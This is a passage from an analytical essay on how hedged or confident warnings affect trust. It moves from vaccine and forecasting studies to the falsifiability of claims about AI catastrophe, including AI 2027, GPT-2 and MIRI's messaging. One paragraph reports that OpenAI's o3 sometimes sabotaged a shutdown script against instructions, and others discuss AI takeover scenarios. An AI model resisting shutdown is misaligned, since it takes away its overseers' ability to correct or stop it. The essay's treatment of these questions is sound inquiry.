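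Half of the participants read a confident announcement in which a representative said he or she could "confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective", told them it had a very good chance of working for them, and promised that it would significantly reduce infections. The other half read that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. All participants then learned that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

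The confident announcement did not win more trust at first, though Batteux and colleagues had expected it to. The two groups also had almost identical intentions to get vaccinated. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but further among people who had read the confident announcement, whose trust ended up 0.34 standard deviations below that of the others. Their intention to get vaccinated also dropped more, although the gap between the groups afterwards was not quite statistically significant.

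The cautious representative was also wrong, since 40% is outside the 50% to 70% range. The caution still helped, perhaps because the representative had admitted that some things might still be unknown, or because 40% is closer to 50% than to 60%. The two announcements differed in too many ways for the experiment to show which difference mattered.

In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested the effect of adding a range to an estimate. In December 2020, they gave 2,165 people in the United Kingdom an estimate of either the effectiveness or the safety of a hypothetical vaccine. Some saw a single figure, some saw the same figure with a range, and some also read why the figure could not be exact. Later in the survey, most participants read an updated figure that was worse than the original but just within the range.

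Giving a range did not reduce people's willingness to take the vaccine at first. The only drawback was that people who read the range and the explanation for its safety rated the vaccine slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. After the update, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to take the vaccine than those who had seen one figure. The result for safety was similar but not significant. Bad news about safety may have had less effect because a risk that rises from 2 to 6 in 10,000 still seems tiny.

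These benefits were modest. The update lowered willingness to take the vaccine by an average of only 0.14 points, so there was little damage to prevent. The ranges also did little to protect people's ratings of the vaccine's safety or effectiveness. Stedtnitz and colleagues measured confidence in the vaccine rather than trust in the people who announced it.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues measured trust in the source in *When evidence changes* (2024). They had 800 people read a health authority's statement that there was no link between a new vaccine and heart muscle inflammation. The statement either expressed no uncertainty, expressed uncertainty without giving a reason, or attributed the uncertainty to imprecise data or incomplete patient records. When participants learned that new data did show a link, they lost less trust in the authority if it had expressed uncertainty. Explaining the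 uncertainty did not appear to harm trust.

In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Dries said it sounded reasonable that franker scientists could have kept more of the public's trust during the pandemic, but that an artificial online study couldn't show this. The participants were also mostly young, educated and used to the internet.

All three studies compared announcements within a single session. They show that an early warning about uncertainty can soften the effect of a revision a few minutes later, but they don't show that people will remember the warning months later.

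### The immediate cost of stressing uncertainty

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020) reports five survey experiments about COVID-19 science that Kreps and Kriner ran with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising the uncertainty of projections reduced trust in some contexts. Downplaying it could increase support for science-based policies in the short term, but later reversals could weaken this gain or even reduce trust.

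An official who expects to leave office before the projections change might therefore find it worthwhile to sound certain. A health agency has more to lose by doing so, because it will still need the public's trust in five years.

Stressing uncertainty can also mislead. A 2026 experiment with 2,989 American adults, described by the German tropical medicine institute BNITM, tested two statements by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some participants read an older statement that vaccines do not cause autism, while others read the newer version, which stresses uncertainty about a possible link. Those who read the newer version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated (University of Copenhagen, 2026).

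Scientists broadly agree that there is no such link, so the newer statement expressed more doubt than the evidence supports. The experiment is therefore a poor argument against admitting real uncertainty. It does show that people can respond to a statement of doubt immediately, while any benefit to the speaker's credibility comes only after a revision, which may never happen.

### Experts who survive their errors

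The announcement experiments suggest that false certainty eventually hurts speakers, but the best-known study of real forecasters gives them less reason to worry. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked them to put probabilities on possible outcomes, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay the same.

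On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules. Tetlock found that their accuracy varied most with how they thought. "Hedgehogs", who explained events with one big idea, made more extreme forecasts and were less accurate than "foxes", who combined many ideas and changed their minds more readily.

Experts whom the media consulted more often tended to be less accurate and more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. The media kept consulting these experts despite their errors. Journalists may prefer guests who tell bold, simple stories, and regular appearances may encourage experts to tell them. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

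Tetlock also went back to experts whose forecasts had failed. Few concluded that their view of the world was mistaken. Most offered an explanation for the failure, and some of these may have been fair.

| The expert's explanation | When it would be fair |
|---|---|
| It will still happen, but later | The expert gave a date and now accepts having missed it |
| It almost happened | The expert also admits to near misses when a forecast comes true |
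| Something unforeseeable got in the way | The original forecast left room for surprises |
| The conditions I had in mind were never met | The expert stated those conditions in advance |
| It was the safer mistake to make | The expert had presented the forecast as a precaution |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | The expert gave a probability, and other forecasts fit it |

The experts often argued that a failed forecast had nearly come true, but rarely that a successful one had nearly failed. Many also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. When Tetlock asked experts in advance how much a failed forecast should change their minds, those who turned out to be wrong changed their minds less than they had said they should.

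If the experts forget their own forecasts, their audiences are unlikely to remember them any better. Tetlock could hold the experts to account because he had written down their forecasts of outcomes that were clear enough to check. A television viewer would have to remember a remark from years ago, find the exact words and decide whether the prediction had come true.

Vague deadlines make that decision harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a recession in any given year. A pundit who predicts one this year will probably be wrong. But if the pundit says only that a recession is coming, and the audience waits ten years before giving up, the prediction has about a 65% chance of coming true, because the chance of ten years without a recession is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

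Political loyalty also helps protect trust in public warnings. Kreps and Kriner found that criticism of COVID-19 science undermined trust more when it came from Democratic politicians than when it came from Republicans. Americans may have discounted the Republicans' criticism because they expected it, and people may discount a rival's complaint about a failed forecast for the same reason.

This is consistent with the experiments in which listeners turned against a confident speaker, because those listeners knew about the error. But Tetlock did not measure how much trust the experts lost, so some of them may have become less trusted even while the media remained interested in them.

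### Warnings that prevent the harm

Warnings are hardest to judge when people act on them, because successful action removes the evidence that the warning was right. This is the prevention problem. If a plumber warns that an old pipe will burst this winter unless the homeowner insulates it, and the insulated pipe survives, the warning may have been a false alarm or it may have prevented a burst.

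Suppose a plumber's warnings that a pipe will burst this winter without insulation are correct half the time, and that insulation prevents nine in ten of those bursts. Out of 100 insulated pipes, 50 would have burst without insulation. Insulation saves 45 of them and 5 burst anyway, while the other 50 were never in danger. Of the 95 homeowners whose pipes stay intact, 45, or 47%, received a correct warning. A homeowner who first gave the warning a 50% chance of being correct should therefore lower that only to 47% after a winter without a burst. If the pipe had not been insulated, the same outcome would have shown that the warning was wrong.

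An intact pipe would count heavily against the plumber if insulation worked poorly. If it prevented only one burst in five, 60 of the 100 pipes would survive, and the plumber would have been right about only 10 of them, or 17%.

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, arose because many older programs stored years as two digits to save memory. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1965 would get 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. Experts warned that banks, power grids and air traffic control could fail at midnight on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies around the world spent years repairing their systems to prevent such failures. The US Department of Commerce estimated the cost at about $100 billion for the United States alone.

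Very little went wrong because of the Y2K bug. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results, and the United States lost data from some spy satellites for a few days. But the power stayed on, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax.

The quiet start to 2000 did not show whether the Y2K warnings were exaggerated, because successful repairs could also explain it. Before 2000, engineers set the clocks on some systems forward and watched them fail, which shows that the fault was real. But Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent much less on repairs than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that the worst predictions were too pessimistic. The comparison is imperfect, since some of these countries relied less on computers, and all of them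 could use software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired.

The people who called Y2K a hoax and those who credited the repairs with averting a collapse both claimed too much. The economist Ed Yardeni had put the chance of Y2K causing a global recession at 70%. No such recession came, but his forecast had left a 30% chance of that, and he could also point to the repairs as a reason. He remained a prominent Wall Street forecaster.

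A forecaster who had said that computers would fail whatever anyone did could have used neither defence, while one who had said that unrepaired systems would fail could have pointed to the tests.

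## Which claims about AI catastrophe can be shown wrong

Claims about AI catastrophe are much harder to check than a forecast that a pipe will burst this winter. The difficulty depends on their wording: what condition they rest on, what probability they give, whether they set a deadline, and how firmly the speaker commits to them.

### The wording of well-known warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. "It" means artificial superintelligence, an AI smarter and more capable than humans. The title leaves out two qualifications. In the full sentence, which Lawfare quotes, they predict that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if the builder is "using anything remotely like current techniques" and relying on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Soares kept both qualifications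 when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all, so they are evidently part of the claim.

The two authors claim categorically that everyone will die if superintelligence is built, and they attach no probability or deadline to the deaths. They are less certain about when it will be built. According to BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed*, they think it could arrive in two or five years and would "be surprised if it were still more than 20 years away". If superintelligence still doesn't exist in 2045, they will have been wrong about the timing but not necessarily about its consequences.

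In 2023, AI scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. This recommendation implies that the risk is not negligible, but someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it. Thirty years without a disaster would not refute it, just as a house that never burns down doesn't show that the owner was wrong to insure it.

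The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", which went further than the signatories, who had only compared the priority the risks should get. A less likely disaster can deserve the same priority if it would be worse or if fewer people are working to prevent it.

The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and strong public support. The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but contains no prediction. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, mentions extinction only as a possibility, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with economic displacement.

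Other speakers do give a probability of AI catastrophe, often called p(doom). The table lists the three statements alongside the estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

| Speaker | Condition | Probability | Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Someone builds superintelligence with roughly current methods and understanding | None; everyone "will die" | None | Categorical |
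| Signatories, 2023 | None | None | None | Firm on the priority, none on the size of the risk |
| Signatories, 2025 | None | None | None | Firm on the ban; extinction only possible |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Not given | 99.99% | Not given | Near certainty |
| Elon Musk | Not given | About 20% | Not given | Personal estimate |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Not given | 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome" | Not given | Personal estimate |
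| Geoffrey Hinton | Not given | 10% to 20% | Not given | Calls such figures "a wild guess" |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Not given | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Not given | Calls any guess a wild one |

Some of these people may have stated a condition or a deadline elsewhere. But a reader of the list can't tell whether Musk's 20% covers this decade or all of the future, or whether most people would survive the catastrophe Amodei has in mind. Hinton and Amodei might therefore disagree about what will happen, even though their figures are similar.

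When a plumber has put the chance of a problem at 20% on many jobs, listeners can check how often the problem occurred. They can't check a forecast of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once. At best, they can look at how well people who forecast extinction have done on smaller questions and guess how far that skill carries over.

### When a conditional claim can fail

Only one combination of events would show the book's central claim to be wrong.

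| | Everyone dies | People survive |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence with roughly current methods and understanding | Right, with nobody left to say so | Wrong |
| Someone builds it with very different methods or much better understanding | Untested | Untested |
| Nobody builds it | Untested | Untested |

Until someone builds superintelligence, no number of uneventful years can refute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. A successful ban would mean the claim could never be tested, which is an extreme case of the prevention problem. So if we're all still here in 2035, that will count against the claim only if someone has built superintelligence by then.

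Testing a prediction of extinction can only lower the speaker's credibility. Suppose a listener trusts two forecasters equally. One thinks superintelligence would kill everyone with 99% probability, and the other puts it at 10%. If someone builds it and people survive, the chance that the first forecaster had the better estimate falls from 50% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 1%. If everyone dies, no listener is left to trust the first forecaster more. Only an optimist about extinction can therefore get credit for being right, but this asymmetry isn't evidence about who is right.

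Even the one outcome that would refute the claim could be disputed. Suppose a company builds superintelligence in 2032, after several advances in understanding how AI systems work, and people survive. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the company's understanding was no longer "remotely like" that of 2025. That would be a fair defence, because they stated the condition in advance, but they did not say how much better the understanding would have to be. Critics could also claim a refutation too early, by counting a very capable AI as superintelligence when Yudkowsky and Soares meant something far stronger.

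*Book Review*, a discussion of the book on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the claim but would add "probably" before "dies". With that change, survival would be surprising but would no longer show the claim to be wrong.

### Claims that audiences can check

Forecasts with dates are easier to check. BroBible reports that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". As reported, the claim had a deadline and no condition, and it was wrong. Listeners can fairly count this against Yudkowsky's judgement about future technology, but it does not refute the argument about superintelligence, which rests on other reasons.

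A theory of catastrophe may also predict warning signs. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to resist being switched off, because an AI that is off can't achieve its goals. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down, even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. This behaviour fits Omohundro's prediction. A likely cause is training that rewards finishing tasks. That is close to the mechanism Omohundro described, but it is less alarming than if the model valued its own survival.

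A warning sign is evidence for a theory only if its absence would have been evidence against it. Suppose a theory of AI catastrophe gives a 60% chance that an AI will behave badly in tests, the alternative gives 20%, and a listener is undecided between them. Seeing bad behaviour should raise the listener's probability for the theory from 50% to 75%, and not seeing it should lower it to 33%. Some people who fear catastrophe say that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. They may be right, but then bad behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence for their theory.

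People can also check claims about a particular model once enough of them have used it, as happened with GPT-2.

### GPT-2 and the model "too dangerous to release"

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it was withholding the full model because of concerns about malicious use and releasing a much smaller version instead. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse as possible misuses. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

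OpenAI's claim about misuse was hedged. The company named a model and several kinds of harm, but gave no probability or deadline and did not predict extinction. In many headlines, this became a claim that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity, and the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton titled a response "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues".

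OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had published a replica. OpenAI reported that month that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that people found the model's text fairly convincing, and that outside researchers thought extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

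The months before November were a poor test because hardly anyone had the full model, but the years since are a better one. Anyone can download GPT-2, and no large wave of disinformation from it has come to light, so the claim in the headlines was wrong. OpenAI's own claim was weaker, that people could misuse the model, and the absence of such a wave doesn't refute it. Whether the delay was a mistake is a separate question that depends on how much it hindered researchers and how likely harm seemed at the time.

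The kinds of misuse that OpenAI listed appeared later, with stronger models. In May 2024 the company reported disrupting five covert influence operations that were using its models to write comments and articles, though the models did not seem to have won them much of an audience. These cases support the 2019 warning about large language models in general, but they are not evidence that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. It is also a mistake to cite GPT-2 as a failed prophecy of doom, because OpenAI had not predicted that it would cause a catastrophe.

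### AI 2027: hits and misses

The AI Futures Project, a research group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, gave its critics much more to check. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has one ending in which humanity loses control and another in which development slows down. The group stated that its goal was "predictive accuracy" and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as it could.

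Kokotajlo had forecast successfully before. In 2021, he wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the scenario's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so his praise is not neutral.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first year with what happened.

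| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year | Wrong: 74.5% |
| OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | Right, slightly low: about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June | Late: OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| AI assistants can order food or book things but few people use them | Right |
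| Companies give coding agents work through chat programs such as Slack | Partly right: agents worked more independently, but not especially through Slack |

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, which can lead to leniency, but they could have reported an average of 75% from the start by counting every prediction separately. They chose the less flattering method because they thought it was better.

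Their grade for coding ability is more debatable. It uses the "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error. Readers who had seen only the published curve could reasonably judge their forecast by it.

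At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. The 2025 results therefore refuted several specific predictions but did not settle the larger forecast, which is behind schedule.

### AI 2027: the moving date

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year (the mode) for superintelligence to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, were later. Many people took the title as a prediction that it would arrive in 2027. The mode and median can differ when a forecast is spread over many years. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and the rest to later years. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecaster thinks it 75% likely that the event will come after 2027.

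The table shows two of the authors' medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 dates are calculated from the reported shift of about a year and a half.

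| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the Irish Examiner ran a Guardian story reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". His dates had moved later, but the AI Futures Project complained that several articles implied it had been confident of 2027, and that they compared its old mode with a new median or with a different author's results. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, but measuring from the old mode to the new median makes the change look like three and a half.

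The headline was also about the destruction of humanity, while the text was about when AI would be able to code on its own. A reader could easily conclude, a year before 2027 began, that a doomsday prediction had failed, which is an example of perceived refutation. The authors are partly to blame, since they put a single year in the title and, as they admit, did not report their medians very prominently.

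In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained that coding agents had improved faster than expected and that METR's time horizons seemed to be doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for full automation of coding, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. That last change was a judgement that a sceptic could reject.

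In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly and felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

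This is close to a refutation, and the forecasters discuss why their model was wrong. The model underestimated how quickly AI would speed up research, which is the opposite of the error reported in the headlines. The result isn't conclusive, since METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be well below 1.7, and the August forecast would look much better.

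Forecasters who revise often are hard to prove wrong, because their latest forecast always fits the latest news. Scoring each dated forecast separately solves this. Kokotajlo's 2018 estimate implied a median AGI date of perhaps 2070, and his early 2020 estimate implied 2050. If AGI arrives around 2030, both will have been far too late, and the April 2025 forecast will have been slightly early.

### "Doomer narratives were wrong"

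On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, White House AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). "Doomers" is a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

Sacks argued that doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, the best models performed about equally well, and companies kept overtaking one another. He also pointed out that models still needed people to set their goals and check their output. The economist Tyler Cowen reposted Sacks's full text in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) and agreed that GPT-5, which he liked, was evidence against both the destructive and the utopian extremes.

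Sacks opens the post with a categorical verdict but later concedes that "this could change" and that the present competition might not last. The facts he cites were largely right, and they would refute a claim that the take-off should have begun by August 2025, but AI 2027 had put it two years later. They also have little bearing on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which concerns "any company or group" and does not depend on one company pulling ahead. Five companies in a close race offer more chances for one of them to build superintelligence.

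Close competition might still count slightly against the idea of a runaway leader. Suppose people who expect a runaway leader would have given an 80% chance that the leading companies would still be level in August 2025, and those who expect lasting competition would have given 95%. An undecided listener should then lower the chance of a runaway leader from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95), or 46%, which is far from showing the idea wrong.

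Cowen found the replies underneath the post unconvincing. In *GPT-5*, published that month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued at greater length against reading GPT-5 as a failure. He conceded that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release. But he argued that GPT-5 looked like a small step mainly because OpenAI had released several improved models since GPT-4, and that the gain over GPT-4 itself was large. He found it indefensible to go, because of one release, from thinking AGI might come soon to being sure it would not.

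Mowshowitz also recorded that the belief spread quickly. A policy adviser reported that many people in Washington who barely used AI were asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". The Financial Times cited analysts who thought that the US government no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to selling American chips and models. Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-5 had caused this shift, because the administration had held these priorities for months. Officials may have used the perceived refutation mostly to justify a policy they already preferred.

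Events up to late 2026 support part of Sacks's argument. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI were both describing rapid internal progress, so neither was obviously far ahead of the other. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not make humanity lose control.

But METR's estimate undermines the claim that the world was seeing "the opposite" of self-improvement. If AI is now speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, the self-improvement that Sacks dismissed has begun, though not yet at the pace of a rapid take-off. The prediction that it ends in catastrophe remains untested.

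### Forecasts that come due in 2027

Audiences will soon be able to check several dated forecasts. Anthropic has predicted AGI, or something close to it, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that events will clearly falsify this by the middle of that year, but notes two difficulties. Anthropic's statements differ in how likely they make the prediction sound, and a company might keep its most powerful systems private for a while, which would delay the public's ability to judge the forecast.

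The same author expected AI to perhaps double the speed of engineering work at the leading companies by early 2027. This forecast may turn out to have been too cautious, because METR's estimate of a doubling was for overall progress, which is harder to speed up than engineering alone.

Lifland and colleagues now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Companies probably won't face that choice in public, so people may disagree about whether the forecast came true, even though it has a clear date. If companies do slow down, the forecast won't be tested.

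Warnings with short time frames are more likely to be judged wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress with "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". That period ends in November 2027. Because Christiano spoke of a potential takeover, a year without one would not refute the warning. But many people will remember it as a prediction of takeover within a year and conclude that it failed.

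Mowshowitz tries to prevent some of this confusion by distinguishing how long it will be until an AI has a certain ability, until humans can no longer change course, and until everyone is dead. Mowshowitz also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and urges people to prepare for either outcome. But in the same post, Mowshowitz dismisses past predictive failures as unimportant compared with what happens next. Listeners who can't judge the technical arguments have good reason to disagree, since the forecasters' records are among the few things they can check.

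## Arguments for categorical and hedged claims about AI catastrophe

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about how certain to sound in public. Some say flatly that building superintelligence will kill everyone. Others give a probability or say only that it might, and some of them think such certainty hurts their shared cause.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has defended the blunt approach. Its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the institute wants the major powers to shut down, worldwide, development of the most advanced AI systems. Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay close to what politicians already find acceptable, and save up credibility. MIRI chose instead to keep "telling the truth as we know it".

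Duleba gave three reasons. First, many organisations are already diplomatic, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public, so MIRI could fill a gap. Second, audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, and probably most important, legislators will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that these systems would kill everyone, including their own children. Duleba accepted that some people might dismiss MIRI or stop inviting it for a while, but expected its reputation for straight talking to survive.

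These are reasons for candour, and they lead to categorical claims only because the people at MIRI are nearly certain. A candid speaker who thinks the risk is 20% would have to say 20%. To argue that speakers should sound certain whatever they believe, one must also assume that certainty attracts attention, that the important decisions will come soon, and that nothing will refute the claim before then.

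### Winning attention

A warning can't persuade people who don't notice it, and the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is hard to overlook or to mistake for a call for more research. Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book reached number eight in nonfiction on Apple Books and number two in the UK. Nobody knows how well it would have sold under a milder title.

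Before the book came out, Soares argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners are more likely to treat belief in the danger as shameful if people talk about it as though they were ashamed of believing in it. As evidence that bluntness works, Soares said that he and Yudkowsky had approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

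The response was better than Soares had expected, but it is weak evidence for categorical wording. Soares reported that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Nobody sent a hedged version to similar people for comparison, and someone can endorse a book for raising a subject without believing its title.

The political record is just as hard to interpret. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had urged its drafters to say much more plainly that AI could cause human extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend of his who had helped write the bill thought that a slightly milder one might have passed. Soares thought the mild message had failed, because politicians still talked about AI as an ordinary industry and because asking for annual reports looks odd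 if everyone is about to die. He admits that the episode fits both views.

In a footnote, Soares adds that by courage he means the content of what people say, and that seeming arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash. So a speaker can follow his advice by saying, without embarrassment, that there is a one in five chance of everyone dying. Similarly, advisers in the sports studies lost credibility when they said they were not sure, but not when they gave a numerical probability.

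Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, thinks the book's certainty will put many people off. In a comment on Raemon's LessWrong post *The title is reasonable* (2025), he took Yudkowsky and Soares to be claiming a probability above 98% that superintelligence built on the current path would kill everyone. He thought "above 20%" would be much easier to defend and would support many of the same conclusions. To reject the 98% claim, a reader only has to find survival more than 2% likely. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, called the book's claim extraordinary and asked for extraordinary evidence.

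Raemon replied that Nanda was reacting more to how confident the book felt than to its arguments. That is a reasonable complaint about a researcher, who can assess the arguments, but most of the book's readers can't, so many will have to judge it partly by its tone.

### How long credibility has to last

An organisation that will need the public's trust for fifty years can't make many confident errors without losing it. Such errors do less harm to an organisation that expects the next few years to decide everything, as long as nobody discovers them until afterwards. Nobody can refute Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim until someone builds superintelligence, so even if the claim is wrong, a speaker who repeats it may never lose credibility while credibility still matters.

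But *The title is reasonable* points out that the book doesn't confidently claim that superintelligence will come soon. A speaker who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty about the outcome therefore can't assume they have only a short time left in which to be credible.

MIRI's goal, that nobody build superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, also lengthens that time. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the book's critics, takes this to mean a ban lasting decades (in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI). Governments would have to enforce the ban through many years in which nothing went wrong, and the campaign for it would have to stay credible with voters throughout, even though the ban would prevent anyone from testing the campaign's warning.

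People can also decide that events have refuted a claim that isn't false, as the reaction to GPT-5 showed. Some listeners count it against a claim if nobody can test it in time. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the matter, since their critics say their work will destroy the world.

A defender of the book can correctly answer that missing evidence counts against a claim only if the evidence should have appeared by now, so the claim could still be true. But without decisive evidence, listeners also have reason to be unsure, and categorical wording does not express that uncertainty.

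### A campaign in two periods

To illustrate these premises with invented numbers, suppose a group campaigns for a halt to AI development over two periods. A hedged campaign persuades 30 people in each period. A categorical one persuades 36 in each, but only 15 in the second if the public comes to think after the first that events have refuted it.

| Campaign | First period | Second period | Total | Total if the second period counts three times as much |
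|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Categorical, no perceived refutation | 36 | 36 | 72 | 144 |
| Categorical, perceived refutation | 36 | 15 | 51 | 81 |

If the chance of perceived refutation is r, the expected number of people the categorical campaign persuades is 72 − 21r, which is more than 60 if r is below 12/21, or 57%. If the second period counts three times as much, perhaps because the legislature votes then, the expected total is 144 − 63r, and the categorical campaign has the higher total only if r is below 24/63, or 38%.

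People who argue that time is short are in effect giving the second period little weight. If it has less than 40% of the first period's weight, the categorical campaign does better than the hedged one even if its claim is certain to seem refuted.

The result also depends on how much certainty helps at the start. If the categorical campaign persuades 33 people per period instead of 36, the 57% threshold falls to 33%. If the campaign has no initial advantage, it can never come out ahead. It may have none, since the confident vaccine announcement that Batteux and colleagues tested won no more trust at first than the cautious one.

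On the other hand, the example favors the hedged campaign by assuming that a perceived refutation never hurts it. People who decide that "the AI doomers were wrong" may not remember who hedged. If the same event cuts the hedged campaign's second period from 30 to 25, the threshold rises from 57% to 75%.

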